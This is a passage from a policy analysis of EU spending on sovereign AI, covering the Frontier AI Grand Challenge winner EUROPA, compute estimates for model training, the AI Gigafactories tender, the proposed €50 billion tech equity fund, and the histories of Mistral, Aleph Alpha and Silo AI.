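| Openness | A release for non-commercial use, or published findings | Open weights and architecture |
| Prize | €250,000 and 2 million GPU hours per winner | Up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's capacity for a year |

According to CORDIS's *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced*, 94 companies submitted proposals to the Large challenge. The winners were Lingua Custodia (France), Textgain (Belgium), Unbabel (Portugal) and Tilde (Latvia). EuroHPC then provided another 800,000 computing hours for the runner-up, Multiverse Computing (Spain).

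The openness rule for these five companies was weak, given that the award was two million hours on a public supercomputer. They could release their models under an "open-source" licence for non-commercial use, although by the usual definition an open-source licence has to allow commercial use. A hospital could perhaps have used such a model, but a company selling software to the hospital couldn't. The winners could also publish their findings and keep their models to themselves.

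The Frontier challenge asks for open weights, which is a clear improvement. The European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026) promises an open-source model, but the conditions mention "Open Science principles" and include no promise to release the training data. Without that data, Europeans would depend on the same consortium for the next version.

The rule on EU control is also new. The Large challenge required companies to be established in the EU, which a small company with an American owner could have been. Companies can also be sold after winning, as Unbabel was in 2025, when the American translation company TransPerfect bought it. The new rule wouldn't prevent another such sale unless it continues to apply after the award. Even then, nobody could withdraw weights that the company had already published.

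The competition is supposed to strengthen Europe's ability to build advanced models, so it is harder to understand why the announced conditions don't require training from scratch. They don't rule out enlarging or further training a foreign model. The detailed guide for applicants may well be stricter. If it isn't, the EU could end up with an adapted model like the Greek and Polish ones, only much larger. That would be useful but would teach its makers less about training a base model.

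### The EUROPA consortium

The Commission planned to name the winner in May but did not do so until 19 June 2026, while Claude Fable 5 was still offline. It chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Milan company Domyn. The official announcement names no other member. *Unia Europejska chce mieć swój ChatGPT* (Petryszyn, 2026) identifies Domyn's partner as Fraunhofer, the German research organisation, and *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘* (葉, 2026) names two of Fraunhofer's institutes, IAIS and IIS.

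The two institutes gained relevant experience leading OpenGPT-X, a project with funding from Germany's economics ministry that trained the model Teuken-7B from scratch in all 24 official EU languages (Fraunhofer IAIS's *Multilingual and Open Source*). But Teuken-7B has seven billion weights, and EUROPA's model should have about 500 billion.

Heise Online's *400 Billion Parameter Model* lists two larger Domyn models, Colosseum-355B and the 263-billion-parameter Domyn-Large, either of which would satisfy the rule on experience. Domyn has compared its larger current model with OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024. Its customers are mainly banks, insurers, defence companies and governments that want to own a model rather than rent one.

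The company also has more computing power than one might expect a prize-winner to need. Stanciuc (2026), in *Milan's Domyn raises over $1bn Europe's largest AI round, mostly in debt*, reports that Domyn's Colosseum supercomputer in southern Italy has 80 Nvidia systems with close to 6,000 Grace Blackwell chips. Domyn rates the machine at 115 exaflops, or 1.15 × 10²⁰ operations a second, which appears to be Nvidia's rating for very low-precision arithmetic. Its peak speed would be about an eighth of that at 16-bit precision, which developers have traditionally used for training.

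Domyn's independence is less clear. Domyn (2026) says it is building its supercomputer in partnership with Nvidia and the United Arab Emirates. Trabucchi, in *Frontier AI Grand Challenge*, also lists Microsoft as a partner, and customers can get Domyn's models through Microsoft's Foundry platform. These ties do not by themselves put Domyn under foreign control. However, the company raised about $1.1 billion in August 2026, some 90% of it debt, and CADA's auditors would ask about large loans.

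The clearest sign of progress since June is Domyn Edge, a small model with four billion weights that Domyn released on 20 October. Domyn trained it on 13 trillion tokens using Leonardo, a EuroHPC supercomputer in Italy. 葉 expects the consortium's own model in 2027.

By then EUROPA will have European competition. Mistral published the weights of Large 3, a 675-billion-parameter model, in December 2025, two months before the Frontier challenge opened, and followed it with the trillion-parameter Large 4. Europe therefore already has open-weight models above the 400-billion-parameter threshold. EUROPA could still add a second European supplier, and it could easily improve on Large 3's poor results in Maltese and Irish.

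### How much computing the prize provides

The size of a model is a poor guide to the cost of training it. During training, each weight that a model uses for a token takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, to produce the prediction. Working out how to correct the weights takes roughly another four. The total is therefore about:

operations = 6 × active weights × training tokens

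The word "active" matters because many large models, like Large 4, use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only a few groups of weights process each token. The European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026), which launched the competition, encourages this design.

Suppose that EUROPA's model uses 40 billion weights per token and trains on 15 trillion tokens. Training it would then take 6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations. An Nvidia chip of the H100 generation can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak and perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ in practice. At the practical rate, the run would take 2.5 million chip-hours, or about 285 chips running for a year.

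DeepSeek's V3, from December 2024, is a real model similar to the example. It uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The company reported about 2.8 million chip-hours, close to what the formula gives. A "dense" model with 400 billion weights uses all of them for every token, so it would need ten times as many operations as the example and about 25 million chip-hours.

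The prize is up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's total computing capacity, so its size in chip-hours can only be estimated. JUPITER, EuroHPC's largest machine, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips of roughly the H100's speed, and the older machines probably add half as much capacity again. If so, 2.5% of the total is about 900 chips for a year, or eight million chip-hours, which would provide 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations. New machines could raise the figure, but the award could also be less than the full 2.5%.

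| | Active weights | Training tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domyn Edge | 4 billion | 13 trillion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| TildeOpen | 30 billion | about 2 trillion | 3.6 × 10²³ |
| Mixture-of-experts example | 40 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Apertus 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Whole EUROPA prize | | | about 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Mistral Large 4 | 49 billion | | about 2 × 10²⁵ |
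| Dense example | 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| xAI's Grok 4 | | | about 5 × 10²⁶ |

The prize is three times what is needed to train the example mixture-of-experts model, which leaves a reasonable amount for experiments, failed runs and reinforcement learning. It would cover only a third of the training for the dense example, so the developers will almost certainly choose a mixture of experts.

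The table also shows that the 400-billion-weight threshold is a poor test of ambition. By this formula, training the Swiss 70-billion-weight Apertus model took more operations than a 400-billion-weight mixture of experts might need. A rule based on training compute or test results would have been better.

The prize provides far less compute than the world's most advanced models use, though FCT, the Portuguese science funder, wrongly claims in *European Commission launches Frontier AI Grand Challenge* that the technical conditions are comparable. Leading American developers no longer publish their training compute, but Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took more than 40 times the compute of the whole prize. Current frontier runs are probably larger still. Even Large 4, which isn't at the frontier, took nearly twice as many operations as the prize provides.

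DeepSeek shows that good engineers can do a lot with a few million chip-hours. But an excellent repeat of DeepSeek V3 would put EUROPA at the level of late 2024, about three years behind by the time its model comes out. The consortium will need the better training methods developed since then, which should improve on that result.

#### What the EU gets for the prize

The prize is worth about $24 million at the rental price of three dollars per chip-hour assumed for the Greek model. Domyn raised more than 40 times that amount two months after winning. If all of Domyn's own chips were working on the project and were as efficient as Mistral's, they could do the amount of computation the prize provides in a little over three weeks.

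Domyn has its own chips, so it is uncertain how much the public computing adds. Domyn may have promised those chips to paying customers, or some of them may not be running yet. Winning may also help it attract customers and lenders, though the effect on the August financing is unclear. If Domyn would have trained a model of this size anyway, the EU is in effect paying $24 million for open weights and support for 24 languages, which could still be good value if the consortium delivers both.

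The prize doesn't cover serving the finished model to the public. Domyn's *Europe Is Defining Its Place in the AI Race* (2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Uljan Sharka, told the Commission in July that Europe can already build a frontier model but would need massive new infrastructure to run one for hundreds of millions of people.

Sharka is probably too optimistic about building models but right about running them. Producing or reading a token takes about two operations per active weight. If 100 million people each used 10,000 tokens a day, a model with 40 billion active weights would need around 3 × 10²⁵ operations a year, more than twice what the prize provides. The real requirement would be higher, because chips usually run less efficiently when serving a model than when training one. Open weights let other companies provide some of this computing power if they decide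 the model is worth hosting.

### What other projects have produced

TildeOpen, which Tilde released in September 2025, is the most visible result of the Large challenge. The European Commission's *Europe’s Open-Source AI Landscape* presents it as evidence that free access to supercomputers already works. The Commission says training took two million GPU hours, the amount awarded, while Tilde reports about 1.5 million.

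Each of these hours provided about a sixth of the computation assumed for an H100 hour in the calculation above. Training TildeOpen on two trillion tokens took some 3.6 × 10²³ operations, so each of LUMI's AMD chips did about 7 × 10¹³ useful operations a second. When a funder announces "two million GPU hours", readers can't tell how much computation that provides unless the funder also names the machine.

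OpenEuroLLM spreads a much larger budget over many more organisations. Twenty universities, companies and computing centres started the project in February 2025 with €37.4 million, including €20.6 million from the EU, and they also use EuroHPC machines. Divided equally over three years, the budget is about €620,000 per organisation per year, enough for perhaps six engineers and little else. Meta has reportedly offered individual researchers more than twice the project's entire budget. The project aims to publish the data, code and weights of a family of multilingual models, which is much more openness than the Large challenge required.

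Germany's SOOFI project received about €20 million from the economics ministry to train a model of around 100 billion weights. The funding comes from the German part of an earlier IPCEI for cloud infrastructure. Silicon Saxony's *Fraunhofer IAIS* (2026) reports that the project presented first results in June 2026 for Soofi S, the first model in its family. SOOFI is meant for businesses, public agencies and researchers that want a transparent alternative to foreign models, so its purpose is quite close to that of EUROPA, and Fraunhofer IAIS works on both projects.

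The Dutch government gave GPT-NL €13.5 million. The model is trained on licensed data, which makes it more interesting as a test of copyright policy than as a competitor to Mistral. A Dutch court or ministry might accept a weaker model to be sure that the developer had permission to use the training text.

Apertus has the best claim to be open-source and is the largest completed public project here by training compute. The Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL trained it on Alps, a national supercomputer. The 70-billion-weight version needed at least 4.4 million H100 hours by the formula, which would cost some $13 million to rent. Public accounts of such projects often leave out the cost of computing because a state-owned centre provides it, so the projects can look much cheaper than they are.

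The UK's Sovereign AI Unit has up to £500 million to support companies with money and computing time, rather than to pay a consortium to train one national model. Its budget is therefore not comparable with that of SOOFI or GPT-NL, although newspapers tend to list them together when comparing "sovereign AI" spending.

| Project | Public support | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Large AI Grand Challenge | €1 million and 8 million GPU hours for four companies, plus the award to Multiverse | TildeOpen, 30 billion weights, released in September 2025 |
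| OpenEuroLLM | €20.6 million from the EU towards €37.4 million, plus computing time | Research models and datasets |
| SOOFI | About €20 million | First results for Soofi S in June 2026 |
| GPT-NL | €13.5 million | Dutch model with licensed data |
| Apertus | Swiss public research funding and time on Alps | Open models of 8 and 70 billion weights, released in September 2025 |
| EUROPA | Up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's capacity for a year | Model due in 2027 |

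There is much less good evidence that these models are being used. Ticino's translation system is one of the few cases where a public body has adapted one for its own work. Download counts wouldn't show how widely the models are used, because one engineer can download a model many times and a hospital can use a single copy for years.

Sharka says Domyn's two main problems are investment and persuading European companies to adopt European systems. None of the announced conditions in either Grand Challenge requires anyone to use the model. A funder could ask for a few public bodies to commit to testing the model before the award, or hold back part of the money until someone outside the consortium has run it for six months. The Commission would have learned more from either condition than from the number of weights.

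### Many small projects

Critics argue that Europe divides its money among too many small projects, none of which can compete. OpenEuroLLM, SOOFI and EUROPA do duplicate some work, since all three collect multilingual text, build software for large training runs and try to hire the same scarce engineers.

But merging the small projects wouldn't produce a frontier model. The budgets of OpenEuroLLM, SOOFI and GPT-NL come to about €71 million. If all of it went on chips at €3 an hour, it would buy roughly 3.4 × 10²⁵ operations, about a fifteenth of the estimate for Grok 4. On the rough count used above, EuroHPC's entire capacity would take just over a year to match Grok 4, and climate scientists and all other users would lose access to the machines during that time.

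The Commission's study of open-source AI recommends funding open, multilingual models and models for particular industries, rather than concentrating only on the largest models. On this view, several small projects make sense if they differ substantially, as GPT-NL does in its licensed data and Tilde's model does in its balanced vocabulary. A third general-purpose European model with slightly more German text would be harder to justify.

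Funding several teams also limits the damage if one fails. The Frontier challenge funds only one consortium, whereas SPRIND starts with ten teams and stops funding the weaker ones as it learns more. SPRIND's approach seems better for untested ideas, because nobody can know in advance which will work. Picking one or two teams makes more sense for a conventional base model, where the methods are known and compute is the main constraint. In either case, the projects could share cleaned text and training software.

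European governments are moving towards larger, joint projects. Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) announced the European Future AI Initiative on 2 December. Under the initiative, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission plan a non-profit research laboratory that combines public computing time with private money. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) reports private commitments of €800 million over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives the initial funding as over €1 billion and says the laboratory should open in the second quarter of 2027.

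The computing would be on a new scale for a European public project. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026) mentions 100 million GPU hours a year, around 12 times the EUROPA prize. On H100-class chips, that would provide about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations a year, nearly a third of EuroHPC's present capacity as estimated above. The governments may therefore have new machines in mind, the hours may refer to slower chips, or other users will have less computing time. AI agents wrote the article, and the number needs confirming.

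EFAI is meant to study new kinds of AI, such as models of the physical world. Like SPRIND, it aims to help Europe find a better method rather than catch up using the existing one. This may be the right approach for a latecomer, but it will do little for a ministry that needs a language model in 2027.

CADA would give the larger projects a more permanent framework through its AI Leadership Initiative, a research programme that the EU and the member states would run together. According to the European Commission, the initiative would cover frontier, industrial and physical AI (AI for robots and other machines), as well as energy-efficient computing, European cloud technology and adoption. It would concentrate on "grand challenges" that cut across several industries. That list is broad enough to include almost anything, so the initiative could end the fragmentation or just leave it in place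 under a common name. Which of these happens will depend on how many projects the governments choose, and each government will want some of the money spent at home.

### Money that ends up buying foreign systems

Another criticism is that European AI programmes often pay for foreign technology. It is aimed mainly at the Apply AI Strategy of October 2025, which has €1 billion of EU money to encourage the use of AI in ten areas, including health care, energy, manufacturing and defence. In its paper *The Apply AI Strategy*, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, welcomes the strategy's preference for European solutions but complains that no binding rule backs it up. The alliance wants the money to go only to technology that is European-owned and European-governed and that runs on European infrastructure.

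The alliance's members would gain from a stricter rule, but the risk they complain about is real. A factory could take an Apply AI grant, hire a local consultancy and spend most of the remaining money on renting an American model. The grant would then count as European AI spending even though it made the factory more dependent on a foreign supplier.

The main reply is that Apply AI is meant to increase the use of AI, which only 14% of EU companies used in 2024. A company that has to choose a weaker tool may benefit less from it or not adopt AI at all. If the gains from using AI are much larger than the profits from selling models, as seems likely, a strict rule could cost Europe more than it saves. A billion euros split across ten areas is also only €100 million each, which isn't enough to create a European supplier in every one.

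The alliance's wording would also exclude some systems that it shouldn't. A Greek hospital that runs Krikri on its own server might fail the ownership rule because Krikri is built on Llama, while a hospital that rents a closed European model could pass. Ownership affects who builds the next version, but funders of everyday AI use should care at least as much about whether users can keep using a system without its supplier.

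Funding for training has stricter conditions but still buys foreign products. The Frontier challenge requires the companies to be EU-controlled, but JUPITER and Leonardo run on Nvidia chips and LUMI on AMD's. Much of Domyn's new borrowing is for hardware, so a good part of it will presumably go to Nvidia as well. Conditions on developers cannot change this while Europe has no competitive AI chips of its own.

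The conditions could do more about what happens after training. An open licence lets both a Polish cloud company and Microsoft host EUROPA's model, and Microsoft already has the customers. Banning American hosting would make the model less open and probably less popular. The Commission could instead use some of the computing budget to keep the model running on at least two European clouds for its first year, so public bodies wanting to avoid Azure can start using it without buying a server.

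## Public money for computing centres and company shares

Governments plan to spend far more on computing centres and company shares than on AI models. The EUROPA prize is worth about $24 million, while the EU and its member states want to put up to €10 billion into AI Gigafactories. In November 2026, the European Commission outlined a fund of up to €50 billion to buy shares in technology companies.

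There are good reasons for the imbalance. Computing is usually the largest cost of a big model, and a data centre is still useful if the first model trained there performs poorly. Drug researchers and carmakers can use it too. Private investors will pay for part of a data centre because they can rent it out, but few will pay for an open model that anyone can copy. A less flattering reason is that governments can divide data centres between countries more easily than models. EuroHPC expects seven gigafactories in at least seven member states.

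### Two ways to pay for a gigafactory

EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Info session* (2026), a briefing for possible bidders, puts public investment in the existing AI Factories at €2.6 billion for 19 centres in 16 countries. The EU and the host countries share the cost equally. But the EU's governments, acting through the Council of the European Union, concluded in *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) that even the most advanced AI Factories would be suited mainly to "middle-range AI models".

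That regulation, in force since January 2026, allows EuroHPC to support much larger centres on different terms. The EU may pay up to 17% of the capital cost of the computing equipment, and one or more participating states must contribute at least as much. A consortium, usually of private companies, pays for everything else, including electricity and staff. The EU can contribute in either of two ways.

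| | Paying for construction | Committing to buy computing time |
|---|---|---|
| When the EU pays | Mostly before the site opens | Over several years after it opens |
| What the EU gets | Part of the machines for at least five years, and time on them | Time on the machines for at least five years |
| If the site never opens | The EU may lose money | The EU pays nothing |
| What is left at the end | Any remaining value, which can become more computing time | Nothing |

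EuroHPC JU chose to buy computing time. Under its *Tender Specifications* (2026), a winning consortium has up to 18 months to open its site, and public bodies then pay for computing over five years at a price fixed in advance.

This protects taxpayers if a consortium fails to build, but they could overpay if prices fall. If the market price of a given amount of computing fell by 20% a year, they would be paying about 2.4 times the market price by the fifth year. When a site expands, its operator can't charge more per unit of performance than it first offered, but this cap offers little protection because computing prices usually fall.

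Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, thinks the gigafactories look more like a subsidy for private enterprise than a traditional EU-funded public resource. That is partly right, but public bodies do get computing for their money. If they pay a fair price, the only subsidy is that a guaranteed customer makes it easier for the operators to borrow. EuroHPC expects large discounts in return, but whether it gets them will depend on how many consortia compete.

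### What €30 billion would pay for

The plan combines the €10 billion of public money with a hoped-for €20 billion from private investors. That averages about €4.3 billion for each of the seven sites, close to EuroHPC's estimate of at least €4–5 billion. But the sites come in two sizes, and each would be built in two phases.

| Per site | Four medium-sized sites | Three large sites |
|---|---|---|
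| Minimum chips at opening | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum chips after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money for the first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money for the expansion | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |
| Planned computing power supply after expansion | 120 MW | 150 MW |

These two sizes explain why some reports mention 75,000 chips and others 100,000. ABC News' *EU lays out $11.4B for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026) gives at least 100,000 for every site, which is true only of the large ones. The numbers measure performance in Nvidia H100 equivalents, so a site with newer chips would need fewer. All seven sites would have at least 220,000 H100 equivalents in total at opening and 600,000 after expansion, 25 times as many as JUPITER has.

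Only about €2 billion of the €10 billion in public money is reasonably firm. The EU has €1 billion available for the first phase, and participating states have to match it. The other €4 billion of EU money depends on the EU budget for 2028–2034, which governments are still negotiating.

The EU might not spend its full €5 billion. It can pay at most 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, so to spend the full amount it would need the consortia to buy €29.4 billion of equipment, not counting buildings. At an assumed €30,000 per H100 equivalent, including servers and networking, a large site of the minimum size would need €3 billion of equipment. The EU could then contribute at most €510 million, about half the advertised €1 billion. If all seven consortia built only the minimum, the EU would pay about €3.1 billion, so the €10 billion is better read as a maximum.

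The public sector would also be a fairly small customer. The EU and the participating states would together spend €400 million on the first phase of a large site. At €3 per H100-hour, the rental price used earlier for comparing budgets, that would buy 133 million hours over five years, equivalent to about 3,000 chips running constantly, or 8% of the site's opening capacity. The share for a medium-sized site would be 6%. Halving the price would double both shares.

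Together, the seven first-phase purchases would provide about 133 million hours a year, some 17 times the EUROPA prize. Over five years, they would provide roughly twice the computation that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, but spread over seven sites and many users. The regulation allows EuroHPC to give some of the EU's computing time to projects building open frontier models, chosen by competition. EuroHPC also wants operators to offer undivided blocks of computing for very large training runs, though only on a best-efforts basis.

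Much of the publicly funded computing time will go to running models rather than training them. In the first contracts, EuroHPC plans to set aside half of this time at medium-sized sites and 40% at large ones for ready-to-use AI services, mainly for public administrations and smaller companies. These services can use open or commercial models, and EuroHPC's description doesn't require the models to be European. A town hall could therefore use its time at a European gigafactory to run a Chinese or American model. That may be the most useful option for the town hall, but it wouldn't help anyone in Europe learn to build a model.

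### Who would use the rest

The consortia must find customers for most of their capacity. High electricity prices will make this harder. The Commission says electricity can cost two or three times as much in the EU as in the United States or China. A large site drawing 150 megawatts all year would use 1.3 terawatt-hours, which would cost about €130 million at an assumed price of €100 per megawatt-hour. An American rival paying half that price would spend about €65 million less.

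The obvious large customers for the gigafactories are Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Open Future, a European digital policy group, objects in *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) that the companies most able to make the gigafactories viable include those whose dominance the sovereignty policy is meant to reduce. Public money would then reduce the risk of building data centres that serve American cloud companies.

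EuroHPC's rules explicitly let "hyperscalers", the largest cloud companies, rent capacity in bulk and sell services from it under their own control. Those services don't have to meet the sovereignty conditions that apply to the rest of the site. Bidders also have to show evidence of demand, such as letters of intent from customers, which probably favours a consortium that has already signed up Microsoft over one relying on dozens of start-ups.

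Open Future also questions whether European developers, researchers and public bodies will want computing on this scale. By building very large centres first, the EU encourages the kind of AI that needs them. This could become an expensive mistake if small specialised models turn out to suit most European users. But running popular small models for millions of people also takes a lot of chips, and operators can use the same machines for that.

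The rules contain several safeguards. An EU-controlled company must coordinate each consortium and lead it in practice. Operators must keep operational data in the EU and run critical systems there with their own staff. A public body made up of the Commission and the governments funding the site must approve a change of ownership, a major change of purpose, or any sensitive access agreement with a non-EU organisation. Operators must also screen users across the whole site, including the hyperscalers' customers.

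The screening restricts who uses the machines, but a hyperscaler that uses them would still control its own service. A ministry that rented Microsoft's cloud inside a gigafactory would be no better protected from American law than in another Microsoft data centre. The gigafactory would still have an advantage over a centre that Microsoft owns, because its EU-controlled operator could rent the same chips to Mistral if Microsoft left. However, governments shouldn't count the capacity as European while Microsoft is using it.

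EuroHPC wants each operator to have a plan, with a deadline, for attracting more European customers. A limit on the share of computing capacity that any one foreign customer could rent would be easier to enforce, and it could rise or fall with European demand.

#### American chips, European software later

Bidders must plan for European-controlled cloud and AI software within four years of a gigafactory's opening. If a consortium signs its contract in mid-2027 and takes the full 18 months to build, that deadline falls at the end of 2032, one year before the first public payments end. European chips are encouraged from the second phase but not required. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, points out that the chips remain American. If two-thirds of the planned €30 billion went on them, suppliers such as Nvidia would receive €20 billion, twice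 the public contribution.

At its June 2026 briefing, EuroHPC told bidders that operators using American chips would have to guarantee compliance with any US restrictions on their use. The briefing was preliminary and not legally binding, but this condition is hard to reconcile with EuroHPC's demand that gigafactories be immune to interference from foreign laws. A European operator could have to refuse a customer because of a US rule, in addition to facing the risk of losing future chip deliveries.

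### Where the bidding stands

EuroHPC opened the call on 30 July 2026 with a deadline of 12 November. It later extended the deadline for large sites to 3 December. The deadline for medium-sized sites is now 4 February 2027 because some governments needed more time to approve their contributions, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). So part of the money for the first phase was still unsettled three months after the launch.

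In *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), EuroHPC JU promised that selection would take place in early 2027 and operations would begin within 18 months of selection. The first large sites could therefore open in the second half of 2028, and the medium-sized ones will probably follow a few months later.

Stan (2026), in *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*, reports that Nokia, Nscale, Skeleton, Telia and Verda want to link sites in Oulu in Finland, Iru in Estonia, Valmiera in Latvia and a place in Sweden that is still undecided. At least one site would have to reach 75,000 H100 equivalents after expansion, so the group can't qualify by combining four small centres. Being British doesn't bar Nscale from joining, but it couldn't act as coordinator while under British control.

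Earlier press reports linked Mistral to a €10 billion French project and Telefónica to a Spanish consortium. In Germany, Deutsche Telekom and the Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl, showed interest, but the Schwarz Group's enthusiasm reportedly faded because the process was so long and complicated. The companies named in these reports did not necessarily submit bids.

### A fund to buy company shares

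The Commission's planned Sovereign Tech Equity Fund (STEF) is meant to keep successful companies from moving abroad or being sold to foreign buyers, which computing centres don't prevent. It would take stakes in European companies working on AI, quantum computing and other critical technologies. The Financial Times reported the plan in late November 2026, citing two officials, according to The News International's *EU plans €50 billion tech fund to reduce US, China dependence* (2026). The fund is less definite than the headline of Stanciuc (2026), *EU proposes €50bn Sovereign Tech Equity Fund for AI and quantum*, suggests.

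The EU, member states and public lenders such as the European Investment Bank would put money into the European Commission's proposed €50 billion technology equity fund to attract private investors. How much of the total would be public is undecided, and details are due in February 2027. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen called €50 billion a "starting point", according to *European Commission Proposes a €50 Billion Sovereign Tech Equity Fund* (2026).

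This is a change from June, when Virkkunen thought the EU was unlikely to take stakes in AI laboratories and said "the main tool from our side is legislation" (Axios' *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI* (2026)).

The EU already has funds that make smaller investments than STEF would. The European Innovation Council invests up to €30 million in a company, and the Scaleup Europe Fund up to €300 million. The European Commission (2026) finished setting up the Scaleup Europe Fund in August with a target of €5 billion, of which it is contributing €1 billion.

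Europe is short of late-stage capital. EIF's *European Tech Champions Initiative* (2026), from the EU's investment fund for smaller companies, puts annual late-stage venture investment at €15 billion in Europe and €85 billion in the United States. It calls the €70 billion difference a gap, which assumes Europe should match the American total. If the target were two-thirds of the American figure, to allow for the EU's smaller economy, the gap would still be large, at about €42 billion a year. But some of the gap may reflect a shortage of companies worth investing in. At €1 billion each, STEF would need 50 companies, and it isn't clear that Europe has 50 AI and quantum companies that could use that much money well.

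Gupta (2026), in *Why the EU's €50bn bet on AI and quantum*, argues that the EU usually meets its targets when it buys an asset or guarantees a market, and misses them when it relies on private money. By that standard, the AI Factories are more likely to meet their targets than the gigafactories, and STEF is the least likely of the three. The European Tech Champions Initiative, which invests in large private funds, is a partial counterexample. EIF says the initiative has almost doubled the number of very large growth funds in Europe, but EIF is judging its own programme, and some of those funds might have appeared anyway. A second, larger round began in July 2026.

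Unlike grants, shares give taxpayers some of the profit if a company succeeds, but they also create a conflict of interest. The Commission enforces the AI Act against companies whose shares an EU fund might own, and a fine or a delayed release could reduce the value of the fund's investment. The Scaleup Europe Fund deals with this by letting EQT, a private equity firm, make investment decisions independently and on market terms. An independent manager makes political favours less likely, but it may also sell a company to an American buyer who offers the best price.

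### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and Silo AI

#### Mistral: investors and customers

In September 2025 Mistral raised €1.7 billion at a valuation of €11.7 billion, the kind of large funding round that STEF is meant to support. ASML invested €1.3 billion for a stake of about 11% and became the largest shareholder. Mistral's other investors include the American venture firms Andreessen Horowitz, Lightspeed and General Catalyst, as well as Nvidia and Bpifrance, the French state investment bank.

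The Scaleup Europe Fund could have provided less than a fifth of that round, so the Commission is right that its existing funds are too small for a company like Mistral. But ASML invested without help from STEF. If a public fund had taken ASML's place, Mistral would have raised no more money than it did, and it might have lost a shareholder with useful industrial knowledge. STEF would add the most where no European company is willing to lead a round, or where the alternative is a foreign investor who wants control.

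Mistral needs loans and contracts as well as investment in its shares. In March 2026 it borrowed $830 million from a group of banks, mainly to buy Nvidia chips for a data centre at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris. ABC News reported in July that Mistral was running one of the EU's largest AI data centres. A company repays loans from its revenue, so contracts matter as much as investors. The French armed forces ministry agreed a framework contract with Mistral that gives the military access to the company's models, and the French and German governments have planned a partnership with Mistral and the software company SAP for public administration. Buying a service also lets a government learn how good it is, which owning shares may not.

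#### Aleph Alpha: capital without enough customers

Aleph Alpha, founded in Heidelberg in 2019, was once Germany's main hope for a large language model. In November 2023 it announced funding of more than $500 million from a group that included the Schwarz Group, Bosch and SAP. Much of this was research funding and future orders, so the company had far less cash for training than the announced total.

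By September 2024 Aleph Alpha had stopped trying to compete with the largest models and turned to software that helps companies and public agencies use AI, including other developers' models. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, said that a European language model was not enough of a business. In April 2026 Cohere, a much larger Canadian developer, announced a merger with Aleph Alpha, backed by new investment from the Schwarz Group. With a Canadian parent, Aleph Alpha would count as foreign-controlled under CADA.

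A larger public investment in 2023 might have paid for another model or two, but it probably would not have solved the problem Andrulis described, since American companies were spending far more and customers could rent their models cheaply. STEF could easily spend a billion euros keeping such a company independent without creating demand for its models.

#### Silo AI: a successful sale

Silo AI is a better example of the loss that STEF is supposed to prevent. The Helsinki company trained open models for Finnish and other European languages with researchers at the University of Turku, using the LUMI supercomputer. In 2024 the American chipmaker AMD bought it for about $665 million.

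Public money had therefore helped a team gain experience training models on LUMI's AMD chips before AMD bought the team. The EU received no shares, no vote and no part of the sale price in return for the supercomputer time. The published models remained available, but AMD now decides what the team works on.

An ordinary minority stake wouldn't necessarily have changed this. A fund manager investing on market terms would have had good reason to sell to AMD at a profit. To keep such a company European, STEF would need a veto over foreign takeovers or the right to match an offer. But a veto might make it harder for companies that accept STEF's money to raise other funds, because investors pay less for shares they may not be allowed to sell to the highest bidder.

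Finland still gained something from the sale. Silo's founders and employees made money in Europe, many of the jobs stayed there, and its co-founder Peter Sarlin has since backed new Finnish AI companies. The EU could get part of this benefit more cheaply by taking small stakes in companies in return for very large computing awards, although start-ups that need only a few thousand hours of computing time would rightly find this excessive.

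### The 2028–2034 budget

Both STEF and the expansion of the gigafactories depend on the next seven-year EU budget. The Commission's proposal, published in July 2025, would combine many separate programmes in a European Competitiveness Fund of about €409 billion, including Horizon Europe. A little over €50 billion of this is for digital technology, which includes chips, cloud services, networks and much else besides AI.

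The €4 billion for gigafactories would take about 8% of the digital part. STEF is much harder to fit in, because if the EU paid for half of it in cash from the same part of the budget, little more than €25 billion would be left for everything else. The Commission will presumably look for money elsewhere or use guarantees, which cost the budget less at first but can bring losses later. Member states must agree on the budget unanimously and the European Parliament must approve it, so the final amounts could be much smaller.

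National governments can subsidise AI from their own budgets. In an "important project of common European interest" (IPCEI), several governments can together support research and a first industrial use that companies wouldn't pay for alone. Each government normally pays the companies in its own country, and the Commission checks that the aid doesn't exceed the project's funding gap.

Governments reportedly want to provide more than €10 billion for IPCEI-AI, the planned AI project. The European Commission says the project should help develop new AI technology and the skills to use it. A separate project for computing infrastructure might connect with the gigafactories. Because the money comes from national governments, Germany can support its companies much more generously than Latvia can, even if a Latvian company such as Tilde has the better idea.

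All these sums are small compared with the roughly €200 billion the Commission estimates Europe needs for data centres by 2036 and the further €100 billion for cloud and AI initiatives. Spread over ten years, the total is €30 billion a year, as much as the entire gigafactory plan. The Commission has since estimated the cost of the wider technology sovereignty programme at about €500 billion.

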